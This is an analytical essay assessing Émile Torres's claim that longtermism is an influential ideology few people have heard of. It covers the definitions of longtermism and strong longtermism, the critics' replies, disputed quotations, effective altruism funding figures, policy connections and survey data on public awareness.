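# Torres's claim that longtermism is an influential ideology few people have heard of

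## What Torres wrote, and what longtermism is

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks of today. A small group of philosophers, most of them at Oxford, developed it in the 2000s and 2010s. It grew within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Longtermists put much of their effort into reducing existential risks, which threaten to cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. One of their best-known critics is Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction who used to be a longtermist. On 19 October 2021 Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, attacked the view in *Against longtermism*, an essay in the online magazine Aeon. Readers have often quoted one sentence from it on its own.

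### The sentence and its place

Longtermism, Torres wrote, "might be one of the most influential ideologies that few people" know of outside elite universities and Silicon Valley. The sentence concludes the essay's introduction, in about the ninth paragraph, though people often take it for the opening line. The essay opens on the fear that humanity is approaching the "end times". The mistake is easy to make, since somebody who shared the essay on the community weblog MetaFilter five days after publication, under the title *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), put this sentence at the top of the post.

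Just before this sentence, Torres says that it is hard to overstate how influential longtermism has become, and lists donors, institutes and official contacts as evidence. Just after it, Torres says that the general ignorance needs to end, because they have come to regard longtermism as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". The sentence therefore links a claim about influence to a warning. Torres hedges both the sentence ("might be") and the warning ("quite possibly"), but not the earlier claim about influence.

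### The basic case

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, sums up the case for longtermism by saying that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that "we can make their lives better."

The first of these claims is about timing. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path, it is just as wrong whether a child steps on it next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill still allows people to give extra weight to those they have special ties to, such as family, and to those who have helped them. The claim about numbers rests on arithmetic. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years. If humanity lasted that long at its present size, about eighty trillion people would be yet to be born, or about ten thousand for each person now alive.

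The claim that we can affect those lives is harder to defend, since most actions have no visible effect after a few generations. Longtermists respond by looking for events whose effects last. Extinction is the clearest example, because it is irreversible. A set of values or a political order that became permanent would be another.

These ideas are older than the term "longtermism". Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw large grants to FHI, argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, made the case to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). Hilary Greaves, who directed Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, worked with MacAskill on the most demanding version of the view.

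Effective altruists came to longtermism gradually. In 2009 MacAskill co-founded an organisation that raised money for bed nets and deworming medicine, and he writes that the thought of helping unknown future people at first left him cold. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) describe longtermism as the field's second wave. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, had shaped the first. Beard and Torres connect the second wave, and a large increase in interest and support, with the rise of effective altruism after 2009.

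### The word, and the strong version

The word "longtermism" dates from October 2017. Until then people in the movement mostly spoke of "x-risk reduction". In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) considered that term clumsy and inaccurate, because someone can want to prevent extinction purely for the sake of people now alive, and someone who cares a great deal about the distant future can work on political institutions instead. Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith started discussions about a better term, and MacAskill proposed "longtermism". At the time he defined it as the view that the value of what we do now depends more on its very long-run effects than on anything else.

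That is a very demanding claim, and by July 2019 MacAskill wanted to call it strong longtermism and use "longtermism" alone for a milder claim. His reasons were partly tactical, as he guessed that most people would find the mild version attractive and that the strong one would meet a lot of resistance. He noted that environmentalists claim that protecting the environment is important, without claiming that it always comes first. In November 2021, the month after Torres's essay, he added a note with the wording that is now usual, "a key moral priority" for longtermism and "*the* key moral priority" for strong longtermism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, MacAskill said that he felt very confident in the weak form and was "less happy to stand up in public and defend" the strong form.

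MacAskill defended strong longtermism in a paper with Greaves, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. In the earlier version, they wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". That version appeared in September 2019 and the revision on 14 June 2021, according to *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, a forum post comparing the drafts. The revision was therefore the current version when Torres wrote for Aeon. It argues that far-future effects are the most important determinant of how good our actions are (the axiological thesis) and of what we should do (the deontic thesis). "Far" can mean anything beyond about a hundred years.

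Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, written for the Global Priorities Institute, explains the calculation. It supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the expected number of future lives is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ if there is some chance that people settle space or create digital minds. They estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of extinction in the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. If the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, each $100 of that spending adds around 200 million lives in expectation. The best charities that work on present problems save about 0.025 lives per $100.

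The gap depends heavily on the 10²⁴ figure. With 10¹⁴ instead, $100 of pandemic prevention adds about 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the charities save. The case for spending on AI is less sensitive to this change. In Thornley's example, $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. If the catastrophe is extinction, that works out at 100 lives per $100 even with the smaller figure. But nobody can check a probability like that the way they can count malaria deaths.

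Greaves and MacAskill consider this reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which philosophers call fanaticism, one of the most pressing objections. They tentatively answer that refusing to be fanatical also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small. They also consider people who care about making lives good but not about adding good lives, and who therefore don't see the absence of future generations as a great loss. They again point to AI, arguing that if it will shape the far future anyway, giving it better values could prevent many bad lives, which matters to these people too.

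The argument needs a further premise to move from what is best to what we should do. The premise is that when some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from the agent and violate no serious moral constraint, we should perform one of them. The condition about moral constraints bears directly on what Torres fears.

### From defender to critic

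Torres had contributed to this literature. Their 2017 book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* surveys dangers from asteroids to machine superintelligence and, according to its publisher, argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities", a position close to plain longtermism. It came out in the same month that MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", which is presumably why Torres, writing in Aeon, describes the book as a defence of "the general idea".

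By early 2021 Torres had turned against longtermism and published a short book online, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, aimed above all at Bostrom's version. The title comes from a passage where Bostrom says that even the worst wars and plagues, though tragic for the people they struck, are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres objects that this trivialises atrocities. But Beard and Torres use the same phrase to convey how far today's dangers exceed all earlier setbacks, so Torres can't be objecting only to the comparison of scale. Torres worries more about how people might act on longtermism, arguing that it has "all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe" if powerful politicians or lone actors take its central claims seriously. In one of the book's examples, a longtermist considers destroying Germany with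 nuclear weapons to remove a less than one-in-a-million chance of a threat arising there.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied on 8 March 2021 in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield 2021). He agrees that many of the criticisms apply to Bostrom but denies that they apply to newer accounts such as Ord's. He says the Germany case is a classic objection to consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and that one can be a longtermist without being a consequentialist. He also disputes the tiny probabilities. Ord puts the existential risk for this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as arms control, might reduce existential risk by 1–10%. These replies work well against the charge that longtermists must approve of mass murder, but less well against Torres's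 thesis, which is about the possibility that someone in power could use longtermism as an excuse for it.

In July 2021 Torres made the case to a wider audience in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in the magazine Current Affairs. The article starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a donor to FHI, that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario. Torres attributes the remark to an "increasingly influential moral worldview" and cites Bostrom's estimate that 10²³ people could live in our supercluster of galaxies. A hundred-billionth of one percent of that number is ten billion, so Torres says a longtermist would rather benefit those ten billion people than lift a billion living people out of extreme poverty.

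Torres next imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. Torres thinks they would have to flip a coin, which does follow if creating a happy life is as good as saving one and only the expected number of lives matters. Torres then says that, with Bostrom's larger numbers, the right thing would be to sacrifice billions of people for even smaller reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty doesn't support that step, because it covers only actions that violate no serious moral constraint. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists had recently proposed such constraints, but answers that Bostrom was still willing to keep preemptive violence and global surveillance as options.

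A similar difficulty arises with a passage Torres quotes from Beckstead's thesis. It suggests that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The passage ends with the words "other things being equal". One reader of the short book in which Torres had already used the passage took those words to mean that this was one consideration among others, not an overall verdict.

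By the end of the Current Affairs essay, Torres calls longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and tells readers to care about the long term without becoming longtermists. Torres had already argued in July, then, that longtermism was influential and dangerous. The Aeon essay added the complaint that hardly anyone had heard of it.

### The rest of the Aeon essay

After the famous sentence, Torres spends the rest of the essay arguing that longtermism is dangerous. They first distinguish it from ordinary concern for future generations. In their account, longtermism rests on the idea that humanity, like a person, can waste its potential, and longtermists treat that loss as the worst thing that could happen. For Bostrom and those who follow him, Torres writes, fulfilling this potential means becoming posthuman, colonising space and creating vast numbers of happy lives, many of them inside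 computer simulations. Any disaster from which humanity could recover looks small next to that goal, so Torres expects longtermists to neglect climate change and global poverty. Torres also fears that some people would accept mass surveillance or violence to protect so much future value. Finally, Torres takes humanity's survival as a shared aim and questions whether longtermism serves it. They argue that technology is the source of most of the existential risk that longtermists worry about, yet the future longtermists hope for requires much more of it. Torres concludes that longtermism may be reinforcing the dangers its supporters want to reduce.

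## Whether longtermism is an ideology, and which version Torres means

Hardly anyone would call it dangerous to say that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Torres has something more specific in mind. In the Aeon essay they give longtermism a "central dogma", that "nothing matters more, ethically speaking, than fulfilling our potential" as a species, and then break this potential into three parts:

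- Transhumanism: people should use technology to change human biology and become posthuman.
- Space expansionism: they should settle as much of the universe as they can reach.
- Total utilitarianism, or a view close to it: the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it.

The parts fit together. If only total happiness counts, a larger population of happy people is better than a smaller one. Space has room for the larger population, and enhancement could make those people happier.

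### Whether the dangerous view is the influential one

Suppose Torres is right that this package is dangerous. The warning in Aeon still depends on the package having influence, and the essay's critics give reasons to doubt that it does. Their objection runs roughly like this:

1. Torres's evidence of influence concerns donors, institutes and officials, who have varied views about what a good future would look like.
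2. Torres's charge of danger concerns the three-part package.
3. Evidence about those people supports a warning about the package only if they believe in it, or if it steers what they do.
4. So Torres has to show one or the other, and a list of donors and institutes shows neither.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at FHI, defended the first step in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, which was on the EA Forum by late December 2021. She writes that longtermists include leftists and libertarians, Christians and Jews, and people who aren't utilitarians. In her experience transhumanism is a fringe view among them, and they agree much more about what to avoid than about what to aim for. They want to avoid extinction and "lock-in", where one generation makes choices that later ones can't undo.

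This is an insider's impression, not a survey finding, but Torres's own reply supports it. In *A Harmful Idea*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong in January 2022, Torres says that many effective altruists, some at leading institutes, find longtermism atrocious but keep quiet to protect their funding. If so, counting institutes overstates how many people believe in the package.

The same remark suggests how Torres could fill the gap. An institute can work towards goals its staff don't share if its donors do, and Torres says that large grants get academics to accept the project's goals without accepting its assumptions. The donors' beliefs then matter most. The Aeon essay gives the example of Jaan Tallinn, who, according to Torres, doesn't regard climate change as an existential risk "because of his adherence to the longtermist ideology". Another FHI employee, replying to the essay on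 the EA Forum, pointed out that this belief requires only a definition of existential risk and a reading of the climate research. Someone who cared only about people now alive could hold it.

Torres later tentatively granted that climate change probably isn't an existential risk as longtermists use the term, and attacked the definition instead. That definition puts a nuclear war that starves nine billion people in the same category as humanity living well for another 800 million years at about today's level of technology. This is a serious objection to the definition, but it isn't further evidence about Tallinn.

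### Bostrom's longtermism and the newer kind

Torres attacks Bostrom's definition. Belfield argues in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* that newer accounts escape the criticism, relying largely on Ord's changes to that definition. Ord speaks only of destroying humanity's potential, and leaves humanity to decide what that potential is for. He proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which people work out their values before they do anything irreversible. If they then chose to stay on Earth and never become posthuman, Belfield says, longtermists wouldn't have to count that as a loss.

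Torres quotes a passage that counts against this, in which Ord also wrote that keeping humanity forever as it is now may mean "relinquishing the greater part of our potential". Balwit answers that Ord objects to the "forever" because he wants future people to have the choice. That seems a fair reading of the definition, but it doesn't quite show that Ord has no preference, since he apparently thinks that most of what is worth having would come after humanity changes.

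The FHI employee who wrote about Tallinn made a broader objection, that Torres's real target is technological utopianism, which some early longtermists had over-emphasised. The employee complained that Torres relied on papers Bostrom wrote years before anyone used the word "longtermism", and left out MacAskill's definitions. Longtermism, on this account, is a claim about when most of the value will exist, and people can accept it while disagreeing about what is valuable. For example, someone who cares only that the world contains exactly one jar of Marmite can still think that the effects of their actions on the very long future matter most, because one jar for millennia is better than one jar for a week.

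This works for the mild view, but less well for strong longtermism as its defenders calculate it. On the figures Thornley reports, preventing pandemics does vastly more good than funding the best present-day charities only if the count of future lives includes space settlers or digital minds. Anyone who argues for pandemic prevention this way relies on part of Torres's package, at least as a forecast.

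Total utilitarianism is the most plausible candidate for an essential part of longtermism, as the FHI employee admits. Torres quotes Carlsmith telling an effective altruism conference that the simplest argument for the long-term future is aimed at people who are already hedonistic total utilitarians, who measure wellbeing by pleasure and pain. There are other arguments, such as the one about AI's values that Greaves and MacAskill offer to people who see no value in creating extra lives. One commenter on Balwit's post noted that somebody unsure which moral theory is right might also follow the total view, because so much is at stake if it is true.

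Another commenter thought this missed how longtermists argue in practice. Most of them put preventing extinction first, and they usually defend that priority by appealing to the value of the future lives that extinction would prevent. Someone who wants to prevent extinction because of the deaths it would cause shares their priority without needing their theory.

The first commenter replied that whether most longtermists happen to be total utilitarians is largely irrelevant to whether longtermism is plausible. That is correct, but Torres's claim is about influence, which depends a great deal on what longtermists actually believe. Torres says that early effective altruists, including Ord, seriously considered the name "effective utilitarian community". A commenter on Balwit's post, apparently Ord, denied that he had ever seriously considered it. He added that anyone who thinks saving ten lives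 is substantially more important than saving one has a reason to care about effectiveness, utilitarian or not.

### The quotations

Balwit accuses Torres of making the package look standard by cutting quotations short. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but omits the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit writes that Bostrom was working out what one theory implies and isn't a consequentialist himself.

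Torres answers that Bostrom's personal ethics don't matter, because the target is the position he sets out, and that Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, also writes about Bostrom's "view" in this way. But this answer understates the problem with the cut. Torres is trying to show that utilitarianism is built into longtermism. A sentence about what utilitarians should prioritise can't support that claim, though it seems to when its opening words are removed.

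The other case comes from Bostrom's paper *The Future of Humanity*, where he calls a disaster that civilisation could recover from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres leaves out the next line, where Bostrom says that perhaps we should regard both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres replies that this phrase has almost no influence on Bostrom's writing as a whole, and cites Singer's objection to a passage in which Bostrom warns altruists against frittering away their efforts on "feel-good projects". Torres has more of a point here, because the missing line makes Bostrom sound much less callous about massacres but doesn't change his view of where altruists should put their effort.

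Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, invented the scenario about bombing Germany to warn politicians against taking Bostrom's argument literally as a guide to policy. In a forum comment about Torres's July 2021 article (now listed under *All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*), he complained that Torres had repeatedly cited him as though he were against longtermism, and had shown no sympathy when he objected in 2020. In the later Aeon essay, Torres does mention that Häggström tends to speak favourably of longtermism, but calls this perplexing. Balwit does not find it perplexing, because she thinks it is a good sign when longtermists look for dangers in their own view.

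### Torres's answer

Torres generally responds that they are criticising a published idea, not the conduct of particular people. Balwit had pointed out that Beckstead donated thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while writing his thesis as a graduate student. Torres applauds the donations but says they don't fix the argument. Torres thinks a theory is seriously flawed if it implies that we should in principle favour people in rich countries, even if practical considerations reverse that conclusion.

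Judging longtermism by its papers is a reasonable way to criticise philosophy, but it makes the warning in Aeon harder to defend, because Torres's evidence of influence there is about people and organisations. The more firmly Torres sets aside what longtermists do, the less we can learn from a list of donors about the view in the papers.

Torres has a partial answer to this. Balwit objected to treating academic philosophy as policy advice, joking that otherwise we would have to worry about philosophy professors getting close to trolleys. Torres replies that research on existential risk, like climate science, has an activist side and is meant to change the world, and that some of its prescriptions have reached extremely powerful people, including Elon Musk. Torres has the better argument here, because Greaves and MacAskill explicitly defend a thesis about what we should do, and Balwit describes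 longtermists pushing for policies on pandemics. Still, if Musk has absorbed some of the field's prescriptions, Torres needs to say which ones.

Balwit also claims that Torres is a longtermist, because Torres thinks extinction would be very bad and tells readers to care about the long term. Torres responds in two ways in the same text. They first say that they would call themselves a "longtermist", though not the sort who could find reasons to bomb Germany, and later give a fundamental reason why they are not a longtermist. Both statements can be true if "longtermist" has two meanings, as the critics had said it does.

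The reason is a version of the trolley problem. A trolley is heading down an empty track. If it keeps going, five merely possible people will never be born, but diverting it would kill one actual person. Torres thinks Beckstead's view implies that we should divert it, and finds that unacceptable. So the deepest disagreement is about whether a happy life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Total utilitarians say it is, while Torres says nobody has lost anything. Someone can hold the mild version of longtermism and accept either answer.

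Other writers have tried to separate the two meanings. The environmental philosopher Rupert Read, who agrees with Torres about the danger, wrote in The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech obsessed long termism* that a particular interpretation had "captured" the term, and called for "true long-term thinking". In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres (2023) criticized radical forms of the view. Specifying radical forms makes the charge of danger easier to defend, but it makes the claim about influence harder to support because Torres can no longer count everyone who accepts the mild version.

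### Two senses of "ideology"

Balwit says longtermism is "certainly not an ideology" but a shared project with room for conflicting views. Whether she is right depends on what "ideology" means. In the neutral sense, an ideology is a belief system that guides what a group does. In the critical sense, which owes a lot to Marx, it is a set of beliefs that hides whose interests it serves.

Effective altruists had argued for years about whether their movement is an ideology in the neutral sense. Helen Toner (2014), in *Effective altruism is a question (not an ideology)*, argued that other movements answer questions, while effective altruism only asks how to do the most good with the resources one has. Feminists, for example, say that men and women should be equal, and secularists say that the church should have no role in governing. Fodor (2019), in *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just)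 a question*, replied that effective altruists also share beliefs and methods that guide their choice of causes. He compared the case for AI safety with similar arguments for other neglected causes, and concluded that evidence and tractability alone don't explain the movement's priorities.

One reader accepted that effective altruism is an ideology by most definitions but thought Toner's slogan was still useful because it keeps people asking the question. Another saw the slogan as something to aspire to. A later forum post, *Learning from non EAs who seek to do good*, is by someone who had spent a year in close contact with the movement and mostly found a community based around ideology.

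Longtermists can't use Toner's defence in any case. "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority" is an answer to her question, and they use it to decide what to research and where to give. They disagree with one another, but so do feminists, and feminism is still an ideology. Both the mild and the strong versions of longtermism are therefore ideologies in the neutral sense. Environmentalism is too, so the label isn't much of an accusation. Torres's sentence about influence requires only this neutral sense.

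Torres sometimes uses "ideology" in a stronger sense, to mean ideas that serve the wealthy and powerful. The subtitle of their 2021 Current Affairs article, which an editor may have written, describes a secular religion that "actually justifies pursuing the social preferences of elites". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres offers a "sociological hypothesis" that longtermism attracts wealthy white people because it gives them another reason not to care about suffering in the Global South. In a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, they discuss why plutocrats like philosophies that favour voluntary charity over redistributing political power.

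To prove this charge, Torres would have to show both that longtermism serves the interests of the rich and that it spreads for that reason. *A Harmful Idea* only cites statistics about who belongs to the effective altruism community, which can't show why those people hold the view. Balwit replies that longtermists are sincere and careful, and Belfield that most of them started out wanting to end extreme poverty or factory farming. Neither reply refutes the charge, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that happen to suit them.

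A better objection is that a rich person who wants an excuse to ignore the poor could find a cheaper one than a philosophy that asks for large donations. Torres could answer that donors keep their power because they still decide where the money goes. That may well be true, but it applies equally to a billionaire who pays for bed nets, so it is a criticism of philanthropy in general.

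## How influential longtermism is, and how many people have heard of it

Torres's sentence can be read in two ways. It could mean that longtermism ranks high in influence among ideologies that few people know, or that it ranks high among all ideologies and is also little known. The grammar favours the first reading, since the words about few people having heard of it limit which ideologies longtermism is compared with. The surrounding paragraph supports the second, because Torres has just written that longtermism's influence is difficult to overstate and that longtermists have been changing the world with "extraordinary success".

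The FHI employee who accused Torres of really attacking technological utopianism treated these claims separately. The employee accepted the sentence on the restricted reading but thought this made it a fairly weak claim. The employee objected to "difficult to overstate" because it is easy to overstate longtermism's influence, for example by saying that the leaders of all major economies are dedicated to it and would hardly ever support a policy that went against it. That probably isn't true even of feminism, anti-racism or environmentalism, which are much better established. The employee wanted to know what longtermists had achieved compared with feminists, environmentalists or capitalists.

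Even the restricted claim depends on comparing longtermism with other little-known ideologies, and neither Torres nor the people who replied named any. Torres does hedge heavily, with "might be" and "one of". Ordoliberalism, a German school of thought that wants the state to set and enforce the rules of market competition, is one serious candidate. It helped shape West Germany's post-war economy and European competition law, yet few people outside Germany could say what it is. Longtermism would struggle to match that record, though it could still be among the twenty most influential ideologies that few people have heard of.

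Ordoliberals count as influential because they changed what governments do. A movement can also have money, access to powerful people, or success in persuading them that its ideas are right, without changing any particular decision. Most of the evidence Torres lists is about money and access.

### The $46 billion

The largest number in Torres's case is the $46 billion that donors had committed to effective altruism. The figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) and covers the whole movement, including its work on global health and factory farming. About $22.5 billion of it belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give largely through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Another $16.5 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Donors who follow GiveWell, a charity evaluator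 that focuses on global health, accounted for $3.3 billion.

These figures were guesses about what people would eventually give. The Moskovitz figure, for instance, is 90% of Forbes's estimate of his net worth. 80,000 Hours warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion, and its *The growth of effective altruism* later widened the margin of error to a factor of five in either direction.

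The movement was actually giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. According to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), global health received 44% of the spending in 2019. Biosecurity, AI risk, other global catastrophic risks and other long-term work together received about $94 million, or 23%. Some of that work, such as pandemic prevention, is worth paying for even if only people alive today count.

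Longtermism was more prominent among the movement's members than in its budget. Of the work that the most engaged members reported, 18% was on AI and only 6% on global poverty. Attendees at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought that 28% of all resources should go to AI and 9% to global poverty. 80,000 Hours noted that longtermist organisations had sent many of them, but leaders at a broader meeting a year earlier had given very similar answers. So Torres had some grounds for writing, in *A Harmful Idea*, that the movement was turning from global poverty towards longtermism.

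Balwit tried to isolate the longtermist part of the money. In 2021 she wrote that philanthropists engaged with longtermist ideas had committed about $20 billion, and that longtermist causes were receiving roughly $200 million a year. She compared the annual figure with the $60 billion the world spends on ice cream each year, which is 300 times as much. The comparison is good evidence that longtermists don't control a noticeable share of the world's money, but it is a poor measure of their influence, because some longtermist spending is meant to change government policy and spending on ice cream is not.

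A fairer comparison is with other small intellectual movements, and by that standard longtermism probably looks rich. By 80,000 Hours' estimates, effective altruism as a whole had about $6 million in committed funds for each of its roughly 7,400 active members. 80,000 Hours considered this imbalance a bottleneck because the movement's funds had grown faster than the number of people who could spend them well.

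Torres replied to Balwit that there is "simply no way that anyone can compete" with $46.1 billion. Torres thought the critics had already lost. Torres also believes the hope of funding keeps doubters quiet. If so, even unspent money has an effect, since a young philosopher may stay quiet in case they want a grant in five years. But Torres relies heavily on what people told them in private, so it is hard to say how common such silence is.

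The money was also less secure than the word "committed" implies. 80,000 Hours had cautioned in 2021 that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. Sempere (2022) calculated that the movement's total had peaked at close to $50 billion by mid-2022, with Forbes valuing Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion. FTX collapsed that November. Without its founders' share, the 2021 estimate falls to about $30 billion. Longtermists probably lost more than other effective altruists, since Bankman-Fried had planned to concentrate on organisations that safeguard the future. The remainder was hard to measure. Moskovitz wrote that same month that Forbes's figure for his wealth was about half of Bloomberg's, which he said was close to right.

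After the collapse, global health still received much of the movement's money. One commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* cited estimates for 2023 as showing that global health was still the core of its funding. A forum tally of grants from January 2021 onwards by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) also put global health first, but by then AI risk was a closer second. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, members rated AI risks, global health and biosecurity among the top causes.

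Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after its philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from raising money or hiring for several years. This counts against the view that nobody can compete with longtermist funding, because a university department was able to shut down the movement's best-known institute. But the movement may get a good deal of new money from the founders and employees of the AI company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Nobody knows how much of this will go to longtermist causes.

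### Musk, Thiel and the essay prizes

Torres writes in Aeon that Elon Musk donated $1.5 million to FHI through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The amount is roughly right, but Torres is less accurate about who gave and received the money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Musk and Open Philanthropy had both funded the grant, then worth £1 million, and FHI was to share it with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

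Musk contributed less than $1.5 million, because Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 of the nearly $7 million in this round of grants. If Open Philanthropy's money covered the same fraction of every grant, Musk paid for about $1.25 million of the joint centre, and FHI received only part of that. Academic reviewers assessed nearly 300 applications, so Musk did not simply pick FHI.

The FHI employee objected that $1.5 million is a small sum by Musk's standards. That is true, but it was a large one for such a small field. The University of Oxford expected the grant to make FHI the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. So the gift increased how much of this research Oxford could do. It also suggests that Musk, who had endorsed Bostrom's book on AI, agreed with him about the subject. It doesn't establish that Musk was a longtermist,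 since people also fear AI out of concern for themselves.

Torres also mentions "large" donations by the investor Peter Thiel to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* includes the Thiel Foundation in a short list of donors who have each given at least $500,000. The FHI employee cited a press report that Thiel had given well over $1 million by 2013. Others have since given far more. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with $5.4 million. Thiel's money helped keep MIRI going in its early years, which matters if MIRI's ideas later spread, but the gifts themselves show only that one rich man was interested.

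The essay contests and scholarships are the weakest evidence of influence. Torres says longtermist institutes fund them to draw young people into the community. Plenty of movements recruit students, and Torres doesn't say how many joined or what they went on to do.

### Washington and the United Nations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, is better evidence for Torres's claim that longtermism is influential. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, and classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, and CSET reported that this brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The two grants total about 65 times the amount Torres attributes to Musk.

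That money paid for a lot of policy work. By the time of the second grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports on technology and security. Torres calls it an open secret that the centre aims to place longtermists in senior government jobs. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, describes the centre's public purpose as policy analysis where security and emerging technologies meet. Someone can do that work for many reasons, including worry about China, so we can't count every CSET analyst who joins the government as a longtermist.

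Torres adds that CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had once worked at FHI and was advising President Biden on technology and national security by 2021. But Matheny didn't need CSET to get into government, since he had already been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run the US intelligence community's research agency. His career shows that someone with longtermist connections reached a position of power, which is stronger evidence than a donation. It doesn't show that longtermism influenced policy, because Torres doesn't name a decision that Matheny made differently because of it. Journalists and later critics tried to trace such effects on AI policy.

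Effective altruists thought they were gaining this kind of access. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2021 that several people interested in effective altruism held senior government positions in Britain and the United States that they hadn't held in 2015. It added that one member in a senior White House job could achieve as much as thousands of others. This supports Torres's view that counting longtermists, or their dollars, can understate their influence. But it is the movement's own judgement of its success, and it concerns effective altruists in general, not only longtermists.

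Toby Ord's advisory work is harder to interpret. Torres lists bodies that he has advised, including the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British Prime Minister's office. Some of this advice may have had nothing to do with the far future, since Ord also founded Giving What We Can, whose early members pledged money to fight global poverty, and has written about getting more health out of limited budgets. Torres doesn't say what Ord recommended or whether anyone followed his advice.

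The last item is a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General, to which Ord contributed. As Torres points out, it uses the word "long-termism". Of everything on the list, this comes closest to an institution adopting the idea. Still, the UN was committed to future generations long before longtermism had a name. In 1987 its Brundtland Commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The UN can call this commitment "long-termism" without accepting more than the mild view, let alone the three-part package that Torres warns about.

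### How many people have heard of it

Torres's claim that few people have heard of longtermism is easier to test. Elsey and Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, report on a survey of about 5,600 American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, carried out between February and April 2025. The researchers gave people a list of terms and asked which ones they had heard of. They estimate that 5% of adults would claim to have heard of "longtermism", and 8% of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

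Claims like these can't be taken at face value, so the researchers checked them more carefully for "effective altruism". About 12% of adults would claim to know that term. The researchers asked anyone who said they had at least a basic understanding to explain it. On the looser standard, which accepted answers that alluded to some of the movement's ideas, only 1–2% of adults had really heard of it. On the stricter standard, about 1% had.

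Nobody checked the claims about longtermism in this way. If people exaggerated to the same degree for both terms, between 0.4% and 0.8% of American adults would actually know the word. That estimate is rough, but the true figure is probably closer to it than to 5%. In *Pulse*, a report on an earlier wave of 4,890 adults in 2024, Rethink Priorities also found that 5% claimed to know "longtermism" and expected true awareness to be much lower.

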